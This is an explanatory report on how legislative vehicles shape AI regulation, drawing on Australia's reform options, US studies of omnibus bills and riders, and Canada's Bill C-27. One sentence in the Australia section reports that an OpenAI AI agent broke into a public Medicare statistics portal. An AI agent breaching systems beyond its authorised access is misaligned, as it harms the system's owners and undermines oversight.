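# How the choice of legislative vehicle shapes AI regulation

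## What is a legislative vehicle, and which ones carry AI rules?

A legislative vehicle is the legal instrument that brings a rule into force, whether a bill, an amendment to an existing act, or a regulation that an agency writes under its existing powers. In the US Congress the term has a narrower meaning. *How Does Congress Make a Legislative Vehicle?*, on the website Causes, defines the vehicle as the underlying bill, whose text legislators can change or remove entirely before they vote on it. For example, the highway-funding law of 2015 began as the Hire More Heroes Act, a bill about health insurance for veterans.

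Existing laws applied to AI long before any legislature passed an AI law. A bank's credit-scoring model falls under lending and privacy rules, diagnostic software under rules for medical devices, and the advertising for a chatbot under consumer law. The Australian Government (2026), responding to a Senate inquiry, observed that AI cuts across all sectors and ministerial portfolios. A government that wants new AI rules therefore has to decide which legislation to put them in. That choice is partly tactical, since some bills pass more easily than others, but it also affects what the rules can do once they are law.

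Five kinds of vehicle carry most AI rules. The first is a standalone act, a statute whose main subject is AI. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024. The second is a bundled bill, or omnibus bill, which combines AI provisions with other matters. In 2022, Canada's government put its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in the same bill as a new privacy law. The third is an amendment to an existing statute. Australia's parliament amended the Criminal Code in 2024 to deal with sexual deepfakes, as the news site InnovationAus reported in *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*. The fourth is a rider, a provision that legislators attach to a bill on another subject because that bill is likely to pass. They often choose a must-pass bill, which they cannot easily let fail, such as a budget or annual defence bill. In 2025, the US House of Representatives put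 a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate removed it. The fifth is an agency rule, which an executive or independent body makes under powers that a statute gives it. California's privacy agency used such powers to regulate software that makes, or helps to make, decisions about people, which US state law calls "automated decision-making technology".

The categories overlap. For example, Colorado's legislators passed a standalone AI bill in 2024, but it amended existing law by adding its text to the state's consumer-protection code.

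### From draft to enforcement

The ministry responsible for a statute normally drafts the changes to it, so the choice of vehicle usually determines who writes the rules. In the Australian Government's *AI Consumer safety priorities* (July 2026), the communications minister leads on a new digital duty of care, the attorney-general on privacy reform, and an assistant minister with Treasury duties on consumer law. The consumer-law work includes surveillance pricing, in which a shop uses data about a customer to set that customer's price. This would have fitted equally well in the privacy reform, and different officials would then have drafted the rules.

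Committees divide their work by subject too. In the Australian Senate, the committees that examine bills follow ministerial portfolios, so a change to the Privacy Act normally goes to the committee on legal and constitutional affairs, and a change to the Online Safety Act to the one on environment and communications. Members and staff who know data protection well may never have studied how developers test a model. A bundled bill makes scrutiny harder because one committee may have to cover several fields in the same set of hearings.

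The vehicle also limits which amendments are in order. A committee of Canada's House of Commons cannot accept an amendment that goes beyond the scope and principle of the bill as the House approved it at second reading. If the bill amends an older act, the committee generally cannot change sections of that act that the bill does not amend. The US House requires amendments to be germane, meaning on the same subject as the text they would change. The Senate mostly has no such rule, so riders are easier to add there. Under the special procedure for budget bills, however, senators can object to a provision whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A member can thus propose an audit duty without trouble in a bill about AI, but the chair may rule it out in a bill that makes a two-clause change to a privacy act.

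The vote on final passage usually covers the whole vehicle. A legislator who likes the privacy half of a bundled bill but dislikes the AI half gets a single vote on both, and one who objects to a rider on a budget bill must weigh that objection against the rest of the budget.

A framework bill sets out powers and leaves most of the substance to regulations made after the bill passes. Its supporters point out that ministers can update regulations faster than parliament can amend an act, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. Critics call it a skeleton bill because legislators approve it before they have seen the duties the regulations will impose.

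An agency writing rules under an older statute has the opposite difficulty, because the subject is fixed and AI has to fit inside it. Under Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, for example, industry bodies draft codes, and the eSafety Commissioner, the online-safety regulator, either registers a code or writes a binding standard instead. According to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings* (2024), the commissioner asked for changes to a draft code for search engines so that it would deal with generative AI. The code, which took effect in March 2024, requires search services to take appropriate steps to keep child sexual abuse material out of AI-enabled results and, where relevant, to make clear when a user is dealing with an AI feature. The regulator needed no new act of parliament, but the statute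 concerns illegal and restricted online material, so the commissioner could not have used it to regulate, say, software that ranks job applicants.

The choice of vehicle also affects who enforces the rules. When a legislature adds a duty to an existing act, that act's regulator ordinarily enforces it, using the staff, investigative powers and penalties already in place. A standalone act can create a new regulator or name an existing one, which the legislature then has to fund.

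### What privacy law and consumer law regulate

Legislators add AI provisions to privacy law and consumer-protection law more often than to most other existing law. Privacy law, which Europeans call data-protection law, governs the collection and use of personal data, or information about identifiable people. It typically requires organisations to tell people what they collect and why, keep the data secure, and let people see and correct their records. Consumer-protection law forbids businesses from making deceptive claims or treating customers unfairly. In US states, the attorney general is its main enforcer.

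Privacy law and consumer law each have a trigger that predates AI. Privacy law applies to personal data, so a model that predicts crop yields from satellite images mostly falls outside it, even when much depends on the prediction. Consumer law usually applies to commercial dealings, and someone rejected by software for a job or a welfare payment is not ordinarily a customer of whoever used the software. Both laws also fit the deployer, the firm that uses an AI system, better than the developer, the firm that builds it. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources made this point about Australian law in general in 2024, saying that many statutes put their duties on deployers and that many address harm only after it has occurred.

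An Australian rule that takes effect on 10 December 2026 shows how an AI duty can inherit the scope and enforcer of the statute that carries it. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes the rule, which comes through the Privacy Act. An organisation must disclose in its privacy policy if it uses a computer program to make decisions that may significantly affect people, or to do a substantial part of the work behind such decisions. The regulator interprets this duty broadly in its guidance, and a decision is still covered if a human checks the output. The rule is also wider than AI, because "computer program" includes simple scripts as well as machine learning. But it may cover fewer organisations than an AI act would, because it binds only those already subject to the Privacy Act, which has long exempted most small businesses. The Office of the Australian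 Information Commissioner (OAIC) enforces the rule because it enforces the Privacy Act. It is also responsible for freedom of information and government information management, as it noted in *DISR proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*.

### Australia's three options

Australia's government publicly compared legislative vehicles before choosing among them. It had been consulting on AI regulation since March 2022, according to a ministerial briefing released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The department's September 2024 proposals paper set out ten "guardrails" for high-risk AI systems, meaning those whose use would subject them to heavier duties. The guardrails included testing, human oversight, record-keeping and an assessment of compliance before a system reached the market. The paper gave three ways to make them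 binding.

| | Adapt existing laws | Framework act | Economy-wide AI act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Separate ones in each act | One shared set | One set |
| When duties bind | On amendment of each act | Once another act refers to them | Directly |
| Enforcement | Existing regulators, within their current powers | Existing regulators, with their current penalties | An independent AI regulator, alongside existing ones |

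The Department of Industry, Science and Resources noted that adapting existing laws would build on rules that businesses and regulators already know, spare firms in a single sector from duplicate duties, and let officials learn as they went. But it raised more objections. Agencies might define AI differently, and some might not do the work because they lacked money or technical skill. Regulators could require checks before a product's release only where their statutes already allowed it, as the law on therapeutic goods does. Firms working across several sectors would face several versions of the guardrails, and harms could still occur in the gaps between sectors. Separate amendments could also each be slow to pass through parliament.

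The framework act would have solved the problem of inconsistent definitions. It was a framework in the sense that it would set out the guardrails and the threshold for applying them, but they would have no force until another statute referred to them. The department expected this to give Australia one place to update its definitions and to leave firms fewer loopholes. But the act would not have widened the scope of the statutes that referred to it. If a sector's law covered only deployers, referring to the guardrails could not extend it to developers. Ministries would also have had to reform their separate laws at about the same time.

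Only the economy-wide act offered consistent enforcement as well as consistent definitions, along with new powers over developers and a regulator that could build expertise. The department listed its drawbacks as overlap with existing law, the work of coordinating regulators, and the time and money needed to find or set up the new regulator. It proposed handling overlap as Canada's bill did, by letting a sector's own law prevail where that law met or exceeded the standard. Officials would still have to review existing laws and judge which were good enough, so this third option is less separate from the others than it looks.

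The paper asked for views and stated no preference. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources answered the question in its *National AI Plan* (2025), published that December. The plan kept established laws as the foundation and left each regulator responsible for AI harms in its own field. Its reasons were flexibility, regulators' existing expertise, and the strength of laws that are largely technology-neutral, meaning they apply whatever tool a person uses. On consumer law, it could cite a Treasury review, which found that Australians have the same protections for AI products as for traditional ones and suggested only minor clarifications. Technology neutrality is the weakest of these reasons, because the Human Technology Institute (2024), at the University of Technology Sydney, had already pointed out that it is only the default in Australian legislation and some laws address particular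 technologies.

Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called the decision a major reversal because it meant the mandatory guardrails would not go ahead. The plan shared only its vehicle, existing acts, with the first of the 2024 options. That option would have added the guardrails to those acts one by one, while the plan left the acts largely unchanged and promised amendments for specific harms. If Australia's AI duties are thin after 2025, this is therefore due at least as much to the decision to drop the guardrails as to the choice of vehicle.

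The government changed course within eight months. In July 2026 ministers announced a set of Australian Standards for AI in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests*, and said they expected to legislate them early in 2027. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), read this as a shift away from voluntary guidance and targeted amendments. Control of the drafting also moved to a new Office of AI in the prime minister's department. The office coordinates the design of the standards and the legislation and works closely with the industry department, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page.

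At first the standards dealt mostly with large data centres' power and water use and with protection for artists. State and territory leaders backed them in August. That month, the law firm Clayton Utz wrote in *Nine governments, one rulebook* that it was still unclear what the planned conditions on "AI training" referred to. A September consultation paper was more specific. According to Neely, it proposed rules for data centres of 30 megawatts or more, and safety conditions, including incident reporting, for training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems.

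The government widened the plan after OpenAI told it in September that one of the company's AI agents had broken into a public portal for Medicare statistics in June. On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced an AI safety regulator to enforce the standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, with financial penalties still to be settled, ABC News reported in *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the proposed duties include outside evaluation of models.

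Australia is thus heading for both new legislation for data centres and frontier developers and changes to existing law for most everyday uses of AI. The changes to existing law have moved slowly, as the department warned in 2024 that they might. Henry Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, described the July consumer-safety priorities as mostly old initiatives that the government had put aside for months or even years. The delay may be due more to a lack of political will than to the number of statutes involved.

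The 2024 comparison was careful about definitions and enforcement, but it treated parliament mainly as a source of delay. A fuller test of any vehicle should first cover how closely legislators and the public examined the AI provisions before they took effect. It should then cover whose definitions determine which systems and firms are subject to the rules, and which body enforces them, with what powers and money. The answers have to come from actual bills, because a government that rushed its AI rules through inside a larger bill might have rushed a separate one too.

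## Do bundled bills get less scrutiny?

Political scientists have studied bundling mostly in the US Congress, and they know much more about whether it helps measures pass than about how much scrutiny those measures get. Scrutiny is hard to measure because it takes several forms: hearings with witnesses, a committee's line-by-line work on the text (markup), time to read the bill, and chances to amend it or vote on its parts. A provision can get months of hearings but no vote of its own, or a separate vote without any hearings.

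### Why legislators bundle

One reason is vote trading, or logrolling, in which members support each other's proposals. Suppose three members decide by majority, and each votes for anything that leaves them better off overall. The numbers show what each proposal is worth to each member.

| Proposal | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | -1 | -1 | Fails 1-2 |
| B | -1 | +3 | -1 | Fails 1-2 |
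| A and B together | +2 | +2 | -2 | Passes 2-1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | -1 | Passes 2-1 |
| D | -2 | +1 | -2 | Fails 1-2 |
| C and D together | -1 | +2 | -3 | Fails 1-2 |

Members 1 and 2 each accept a small loss on the other's proposal in return for a larger gain on their own. They could instead promise to support each other in two separate votes, but whoever won the first vote might then break the promise. A single bill removes that risk because the two proposals pass or fail together.

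In this example the three members gain 2 points between them. But if Member 3 lost three points from each of A and B instead of one, the totals would be +2, +2 and -6. The package would still pass because the other two members are a majority, even though the group as a whole would be worse off.

Bundling can also defeat a proposal that had enough votes. C passes alone, but Member 1 dislikes D more than she likes C, so she votes against a bill that combines them. A government that adds a disputed part to a popular bill therefore risks losing both.

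*Hitching a Ride* (Krutz, 2001), a book on omnibus bills in Congress, describes other motives for bundling. In 1985-86, congressional leaders wanted to renew the Small Business Administration, which President Reagan had long tried to abolish. They put the renewal in an omnibus bill whose other main parts he favoured, and he signed it. In 1982, Senate leaders attached a lapsed airport-development programme to a tax bill. On its own, the programme would have had to go through nine committees. Part of the aim was to avoid scrutiny. Norman Mineta, who chaired the House subcommittee on aviation, approved of the tactic, saying, "We would otherwise have had contentious amendments offered."

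### What the large studies counted

Krutz began with 1,180 major bills from 1949 to 1994, chosen mainly by how much space they received in *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress. He classed a bill as omnibus if it covered either at least three of 19 broad policy areas or at least ten narrower topics, and was also more than one standard deviation longer than the average major bill. About a fifth of the bills (242) met this definition, and Congress enacted over 98% of those.

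He then examined 3,190 bills that Congress had seriously considered between 1979 and 1994. Leaders had attached 511 of them, or 16%, to omnibus bills. Of those, 98% became law, compared with 28% of the rest. This gap does not measure how much attachment would help an average bill, because leaders chose which bills to attach. They were more likely to choose bills that faced opposition in Congress or from the president, and bills in fields that many committees shared. Health, which was shared by 22 committees, supplied the most attachments.

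Leaders were also much less likely to attach the most prominent bills to omnibus packages. Krutz argues that this is because members and presidents want a say on large changes and would punish leaders who hid them in a package. He concludes that omnibus bills are most useful for medium-sized policy changes.

More recent research has used software to look for bundling in the text of bills. *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures* (Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp, 2014) proposed a method, similar to plagiarism detection, that searches for passages that laws share with other bills. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas Salleras, Denny and Wilkerson, 2019) used text matching to find "hitchhikers", bills that become law as provisions of other bills. According to Vick (2022), a doctoral dissertation that reused the 2019 paper's data, they cover more than 92,000 bills from 1993 to 2014.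 Each bill either became law on its own, became law inside another bill, or failed.

About half of the bills that became law did so as hitchhikers, meaning they were inserted into other bills, according to the three researchers' own summary on LegBranch, *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*. Counting hitchhikers doubles the number of members who can claim at least one success, and many of the added members belong to the minority party or hold no leadership post. The true share of hitchhikers is probably higher, because the method counted only whole bills from the same two-year Congress and missed cases where legislators copied part of a bill or revived an older one.

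Vick regrouped the House data by member and found that, in an average Congress, about 33% of majority-party members and 17% of minority-party members had sponsored at least one hitchhiker. The data don't include failed attempts to attach a bill, so they can't be used to calculate how often attempts succeed.

Both projects measured whether bills passed. Neither compared the number of hearings, witnesses, amendments or days of notice for bundled and separate bills, so they don't establish whether bundling reduces scrutiny. Krutz does say that committees often rush omnibus bills through with less consideration than usual, but he cites earlier scholars and individual cases for this.

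### What happened before the final vote

Krutz compares the Smoot-Hawley tariff of 1930 with the omnibus trade act of 1988. The tariff went through one committee in each chamber. The House committee heard more than 1,100 witnesses over 43 days and five evenings, and the full Senate debated the bill for months. The 1988 act combined scores of bills and involved 14 House committees and nine Senate committees. The full House then spent one day on it and the full Senate four weeks, and neither changed the text much. More committees examined the later law, but members outside them had less chance to change it. Congress changed in many other ways between 1930 and 1988, so bundling may not be the main cause of the difference.

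Bundling most clearly reduces scrutiny by leaving members less time to read the bill. Senator John McCain said that members couldn't see the omnibus budget bill of autumn 1998 until the day before the final vote, and that its pages were scattered around a cloakroom. When a reporter asked Senator Robert Byrd whether he knew what was in the package, he replied, "Only God knows what's in this monstrosity."

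The study closest to the question of scrutiny is more favourable to bundling. In *Just How Unorthodox?*, Reynolds and Hanson (2023) examined bills on other subjects that Congress had added to omnibus spending packages, such as the laws on health benefits for miners and a land exchange in Alaska in the 2017 package. They checked whether these bills had received their own hearings, markups or votes beforehand, and interviewed people about how the packages come together.

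Reynolds and Hanson distinguish whether the process is formal, with public hearings and recorded votes, from whether a few party leaders control it. Critics of omnibus bills often treat these as one question. They found that lawmaking on these additions was informal but not centralised. The committees responsible for each subject still decided what went in and worked on the content, ordinary members could get their proposals considered, and the additions had support from both parties. Much of this work happened in private, so a researcher who counted only hearings and votes would miss it.

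The finding weakens the claim that nobody examines bundled provisions, but it does less to rebut the complaint that the public cannot follow the examination. When committee staff negotiate in private, outside experts have no hearing to testify at and no draft to criticise. Even if the staff are diligent, this could be a serious loss for a technical subject such as AI, where much of the expertise is outside the legislature.

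A bill with one main subject can also get few hearings. Reynolds and Hanson mention the 2017 US tax law, which had far fewer hearings, witnesses and reports than the 1986 reform its supporters often compared it to. Party leaders controlled the writing of the 2017 bill and wanted it passed quickly.

### The case for bundling

Considering related rules together can improve scrutiny. In 1950, Congress combined its general spending bills into one measure for the first time. Supporters argued that members could now compare total proposed spending with expected tax receipts, which had been hard to do with separate bills. The same reasoning applies to two laws that share definitions or a regulator, since a committee that sees only one may miss a conflict with the other. It does not justify combining unrelated measures.

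Bundling also gives small measures a chance of reaching a vote. Members introduce around 10,000 bills in a typical Congress and about 300 become law, according to LegBranch. One omnibus package that passed included a congressman's bill to transfer a parcel of national forest to the small town of Alpine, Arizona, for a school. The Senate probably would not have set aside time to consider that bill separately.

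A provision may have been studied for years before it joins a larger bill. The vehicle for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-care law, was a seven-page House bill about mortgage help for service personnel, which grew to 900 pages. The act's rules on nursing-home transparency came from a Republican-sponsored bill that members of both parties had worked on in committee for years. LegBranch also suggests that bills that pass inside larger ones are more likely than other bills to be judged on their merits, because they attract less attention and so less partisan conflict. This is plausible for the nursing-home rules, but low visibility would help a bad provision just as much.

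Krutz considers the loss of deliberation a real drawback but still thinks omnibus bills are worth having, as long as leaders do not use them for everything. He would want a very major change to go through the full process in a separate bill.

### Rules that limit bundling

Most US states forbid a bill from covering more than one subject. Michael Gilbert's *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006) counts such clauses in 43 state constitutions. A court can strike down all or part of a law that breaks the rule, but it is hard to decide what counts as one subject, and judges often accept a broad label. "Health", for example, could cover nearly anything a hospital does. Legislators can also trade votes within a single subject. The 1930 tariff raised duties on over 20,000 items, which gave members of Congress many duties to trade votes on.

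Gilbert argues that courts should use the single-subject rule against riders but not against logrolls. In a logroll, such as A and B above, a majority prefers the whole package to no package. A rider is attached to a bill that would have passed without it. Suppose a popular bill is worth +3, +3 and -1 to the three members, and someone attaches a rider worth -1, -1 and +3. The combined bill is worth +2 to each member and passes unanimously, although two of the three would have removed the rider if they could have voted on it separately. In practice, a judge would have to guess how legislators valued each part to tell a rider from a logroll.

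The US Constitution has no single-subject clause. Congress relies on narrower rules of its own, such as the Senate's Byrd rule for certain budget bills.

Other rules protect the time available to read a bill. In 2016, California voters approved Proposition 54, which requires a bill to be in print for 72 hours before final passage. It was aimed partly at trailer bills, which accompany the state budget and can change policy on almost anything. CalMatters (2024) argued in a commentary that legislative leaders often find ways to limit the chances to see what these bills contain. The governor's finance department had just listed 77 of them for the coming budget, and most of their details were still unsettled. A reader can find an objectionable clause in 72 hours, but that leaves hardly any time to hold a hearing on it.

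Standing Order 69.1 of Canada's House of Commons, adopted in 2017, lets the Speaker put groups of clauses in some government bills to separate votes. It covers bills that affect more than one act and have no common element, or that link unrelated matters. The Speaker can divide the votes at second reading, when the House approves a bill in principle, and at third reading, when it passes the final text. The House still holds one debate at each stage. The order exempts bills whose main purpose is to implement a budget, if they contain only measures announced in the budget.

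The Speaker first applied the order to a budget bill, C-63, in November 2017. According to the House of Commons of Canada's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Geoff Regan 2015*, he found four measures that the budget had not mentioned, including a change to the tax on beer made from concentrate, and gave each its own vote. He refused to separate an investment in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank because he considered it the same policy, even though the bill authorised roughly C$480 million and the budget speech had promised C$256 million. Any group of clauses that was voted down would be removed from the bill, and the rest would go to the finance committee.

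The 2025 example, Bill C-5, joined an act on trade barriers between provinces to an act that speeds up approval of major projects. On 20 June, the New Democrat MP Jenny Kwan asked for separate votes, and the Speaker divided the vote at third reading, after the committee had finished its work. openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #20 of the 45th Parliament, 1st session* records a Bloc Québécois MP telling the House that the committee had reached its clause-by-clause study after midnight, when members could no longer vote on each clause separately. Dividing the final vote could not make up for that. In this case, the rushed timetable damaged scrutiny at least as much as the bundling did.

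The Canadian Senate has no equivalent rule. When a senator asked for a split vote on the same bill, the Speaker refused, reasoning that rejecting half a bill would amount to amending it and that senators could propose amendments at third reading (Senate of Canada, *One Canadian Economy Bill*, 2025).

The clearest statement of the order's limits is a Speaker's ruling from 1 June 2026 (openparliament.ca, 2026). Bill C-31, a budget bill, included a new system for handling air travel complaints. The member for Mirabel wanted the House to vote on the system separately and the transport committee to study it. The Speaker granted the separate vote because the budget had not announced the system. But he said he had no power to send parts of a bill to different committees, so the system would go to the finance committee with the rest of the bill unless the House decided otherwise.

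In the worked example, a divided vote would have let members pass C and reject D. A and B would also have failed unless Members 1 and 2 kept their bargain. In Canada, where MPs usually vote with their party, the main use of divided votes may be to let opposition parties support one part of a bill and oppose another on the record. The Speaker allowed this in 2022 by ordering separate votes on parts of Bill C-27, which contained Canada's proposed AI act.

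### When the bill leaves out the rules

All these rules depend on the bill containing the policy. A skeleton bill can stay on one subject, spend months in the right committee and still give members little to examine, because it leaves the duties to be set later.

In *Democracy Denied?* (2021), the House of Lords committee on delegated powers argued that UK governments had moved too much lawmaking from Parliament to ministers, and that skeleton bills should be rare and come with a full justification. Its main concern was the regulations ministers make after a bill passes. Parliament can amend a bill line by line, but it can normally only accept or reject regulations, and it almost never rejects them. The government replied that broad powers are sometimes necessary because ministers need to fill in technical detail and respond to changing circumstances.

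The government's argument for leaving details to regulations is reasonable when the details are technical, such as the format of an incident report, but much weaker when the regulations decide who must obey the law. If an AI bill leaves the meaning of "high-risk" to ministers, legislators cannot tell whether they are voting to regulate a few firms or several thousand.

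## What happened when Canada put its AI act inside a privacy bill?

Canada's Liberal government introduced Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill would have created a privacy law for businesses, a tribunal to rule on privacy penalties, and the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). Opposition MPs tried four times to separate AIDA from the rest of the bill. It was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when the parliamentary session ended and all unfinished government bills died.

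### Three acts in one bill

The government had spent years preparing the privacy half of the bill. It began consulting on digital policy in June 2018, published a set of principles called the Digital Charter in 2019, and then issued a discussion paper on reforming the business privacy law, which dated from 2000. In November 2020 it introduced Bill C-11, which contained a privacy act and a tribunal act but no AI act. That bill died in August 2021, when Parliament was dissolved for an election. *Legislative Summary of Bill C-27* (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022) reports that the new bill kept the content of C-11, with some changes, and added AIDA.

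The privacy half of the bill would also have regulated some uses of AI, giving people a right to an explanation when an automated system made a decision about them. The Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government, could have ordered firms to comply with the act and recommended penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever was higher. The new tribunal would have decided whether to impose them.

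AIDA's main duties would have fallen on those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems, who would have had to identify, assess and reduce the risk that a system would cause harm or produce biased output. According to the law firm Blakes, they would also have had to publish a plain-language description of the system and notify the minister if it caused material harm or was likely to. The minister could have ordered a firm to stop using a high-impact system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. Some offences would have carried fines or prison sentences.

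AIDA left the criteria for high-impact systems to regulations that the government had yet to write, and it did not define "material harm." One MP asked, in a speech recorded on openparliament.ca, "When will we know what the bill means?" AIDA was close to a skeleton bill, although the privacy act beside it was detailed.

The layout of the bill became important later. The entire privacy act was in clause 2, and all of AIDA was in clause 39.

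### A separate vote for AIDA

On 22 November 2022 Peter Julian, House leader of the New Democratic Party (NDP), asked the Speaker to give AIDA its own vote under Standing Order 69.1. He argued that the two privacy acts belonged together, since both came from C-11, and that AIDA did not directly concern privacy or the exchange of personal information. The Conservatives, the largest opposition party, agreed. In a speech posted on openparliament.ca, their House leader pointed to a 2018 ruling in which Speaker Geoff Regan kept two acts together because each referred repeatedly to bodies and processes that the other set up. AIDA's only link of this kind was a definition of "personal information" borrowed from the new privacy act. It did not mention the tribunal act.

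The government replied the next day that privacy was the theme of the whole bill. It argued that the three acts formed a single framework because privacy law alone did not protect people well enough from AI systems. It said dividing them would stop members from considering all the risks that AI posed to personal information.

In his ruling of 28 November, available on openparliament.ca, the Speaker accepted that the three acts shared a broad theme but found this insufficient to justify a single vote, because AIDA had only one cross-reference to the other parts. He ordered one vote on the two privacy acts and another on AIDA.

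Counting cross-references is a sensible way to decide whether members can vote on two acts separately. It is less useful for deciding whether a committee should study them together, because two laws can regulate the same firm without mentioning each other. For example, an employer that used software to rank job applicants might have had duties under the privacy act for the applicants' data and under AIDA for biased results. But the government's case for a single framework also had a weakness, because the AI rule most closely tied to personal data, the right to an explanation, was in the privacy act and would have stayed there if the House had split the bill.

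Elizabeth May, a Green MP, doubted that a separate vote would help much. In a speech published on openparliament.ca, she said she did not know whether the committee could set aside witnesses for the AI part alone.

In separate votes on 24 April 2023, the House passed the privacy acts at second reading by 205 votes to 109 and AIDA by 203 to 112, according to the House of Commons' *Journals* (2023). The Liberals, the NDP, the Bloc Québécois and the Greens supported both parts, and the Conservatives opposed both. Kevin Vuong, an independent, was the only MP to change sides, voting for the privacy acts and against AIDA. The rest of the difference between the two tallies came from members who missed one of the votes. Dividing the vote did not change the bill, but it showed that AIDA had majority support of its own, at least in principle. The House then sent the whole bill to its industry and technology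 committee.

### Two Conservative motions to split the bill

In June 2023, before the committee had held a hearing on the bill, the Conservatives moved to divide it into three. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #214*, the Conservative MP Rick Perkins described the bill as 120 pages of changes affecting every person and business in the country. He said the government had taken a modest rewrite of C-11 and "bolted on" an AI act that had nothing to do with it. He also objected to AIDA's substance, saying the same minister would define what the law covered, decide whether a firm had broken it, and impose the fine.

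Kevin Lamoureux, a Liberal parliamentary secretary, called the motion a way of killing time. He found it comical that the Conservatives recommended more bills when they filibustered at every opportunity. He had a point about procedure, since three bills would have needed three sets of debates and votes. The Bloc's Yves Perron also dismissed the motion as a stunt to delay the agenda.

The Conservatives tried again on 30 November 2023, this time proposing to remove only AIDA. Michelle Rempel Garner based her argument on the date, the first anniversary of ChatGPT's release. In openparliament.ca's *House of Commons Hansard #259*, she compares AIDA to rules for scribes that legislators were still debating after the printing press arrived. She wanted the government to redraft it after consulting academics, industry and civil society, and to coordinate with trading partners that were further ahead.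 Her colleague Ryan Williams said he had asked seven witnesses to rate AIDA out of ten, and six had given it a one.

Rempel Garner then moved to adjourn the debate, which she said would have let the House decide whether to split the bill. The House voted the motion down, and the bill remained whole. The Conservatives had opposed both halves at second reading, so it is hard to tell how much they proposed the split to improve scrutiny and how much to delay the bill.

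### The minister rewrites AIDA

The committee held its first hearing on 26 September 2023, 15 months after the government introduced the bill. The innovation minister, François-Philippe Champagne, told members that he was considering amendments to both the privacy act and AIDA, but he brought no text. Two days later the committee demanded the drafts. He sent an overview on 3 October and the wording of the AIDA amendments on 28 November, after the committee had met ten times on the bill.

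The amendments changed the act substantially:

| | AIDA in June 2022 | With the minister's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact systems | Those meeting criteria in future regulations | Those intended for uses in seven listed classes |
| Changes to scope | Cabinet writes the criteria | Cabinet can add, alter or remove classes after weighing set factors |
| General-purpose systems | No separate duties | Separate duties |
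| Start of duties | Could apply during design and development | Apply once a system is on the market or in use |

The seven classes covered employment, access to services and their price, biometric data, the moderation and ranking of online content, health care and emergency services, courts and administrative bodies, and policing. They excluded medical devices, which Health Canada already checked before sale. The list answered the main complaint about the original text because legislators could now see roughly whom they were regulating. Cabinet could still change the list by regulation, but it would have to consider how severe the possible harm was, who might suffer it, and whether another law already dealt with the problem.

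In his letter to the committee, published by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), Champagne argued that Parliament had to pass AIDA now because AI systems would otherwise stay unregulated for many more years, and people would struggle to change their expectations once the technology was everywhere. He called the amendments "substantial and interlinked" and asked members to review them as a whole. This request was awkward because the hearings were already halfway through, and earlier witnesses had prepared their evidence on a text he intended to replace.

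Members heard from 137 witnesses and received 113 written briefs on the bill, according to a January 2025 count by the AI governance researcher Blair Attard-Frost. AIDA's critics had months of hearings, which outsiders don't get with many US omnibus packages, but they shared the time with people who had come to discuss privacy.

### Stuck on clause 2

The committee began its clause-by-clause study on 8 April 2024 with 156 amendments to clause 2 alone, according to the chair in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #116 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The first concerned the numbering of a schedule and passed by six votes to five. The NDP's Brian Masse said the whole bill had more than 200 amendments, while most bills attract a dozen at most.

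Members made some progress on the privacy act. The IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, reported in May that they had agreed unanimously on a definition of "sensitive personal information". The Conservatives then proposed letting the Privacy Commissioner impose penalties himself and abolishing the planned tribunal, but the committee never settled this.

In the House of Commons' *Evidence* (2024) for 29 May, Samir Chhabra, an industry department official, said that the body that investigates a firm should not also decide its punishment. He warned that without the tribunal, courts would very probably overturn the commissioner's penalties on constitutional grounds, leaving Canada with the weak regulator it already had. He cited Ireland, where another body must confirm the privacy regulator's fines, and New Zealand, where a human rights tribunal awards damages.

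Conservative MP Brad Vis answered that former privacy commissioner Daniel Therrien expected the tribunal to cause delays and duplicate existing work. Alberta's commissioner worried that it would interfere with joint investigations. Vis also objected that only three of up to six members needed experience in privacy or information law. The NDP was concerned that political appointees could overrule an independent commissioner.

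Both sides could accept some separation between investigating and punishing, but they disagreed about whether it required a new institution. Chhabra acknowledged that some countries separate the two functions within one body, but his department thought this would be very hard to do in the commissioner's office, partly because the office also oversees the government's handling of personal data. The dispute did not concern AIDA, which the minister would have enforced.

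After its summer break, the committee returned to the same amendment on 19 September 2024. Members spent most of their three meetings that month on other business, including loans to young entrepreneurs, contracts with a federal clean-technology fund, and subsidies for electric-vehicle batteries. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #134 for Industry, Science and Technology*, the Bloc's Jean-Denis Garon complained that a "circus of motions" could use up months. He said his party had always wanted to split the bill and pass it in pieces, and that some provinces were waiting for the federal privacy law before changing their own.

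The last meeting took place on 26 September. The chair welcomed two officials who had come to answer questions about the bill and told them he had little hope that anyone would ask any, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The House of Commons' *Minutes of Proceedings* (2024) show that members returned briefly to clause 2 and the amendment on penalties, then moved on to batteries and an argument about who was delaying the bill.

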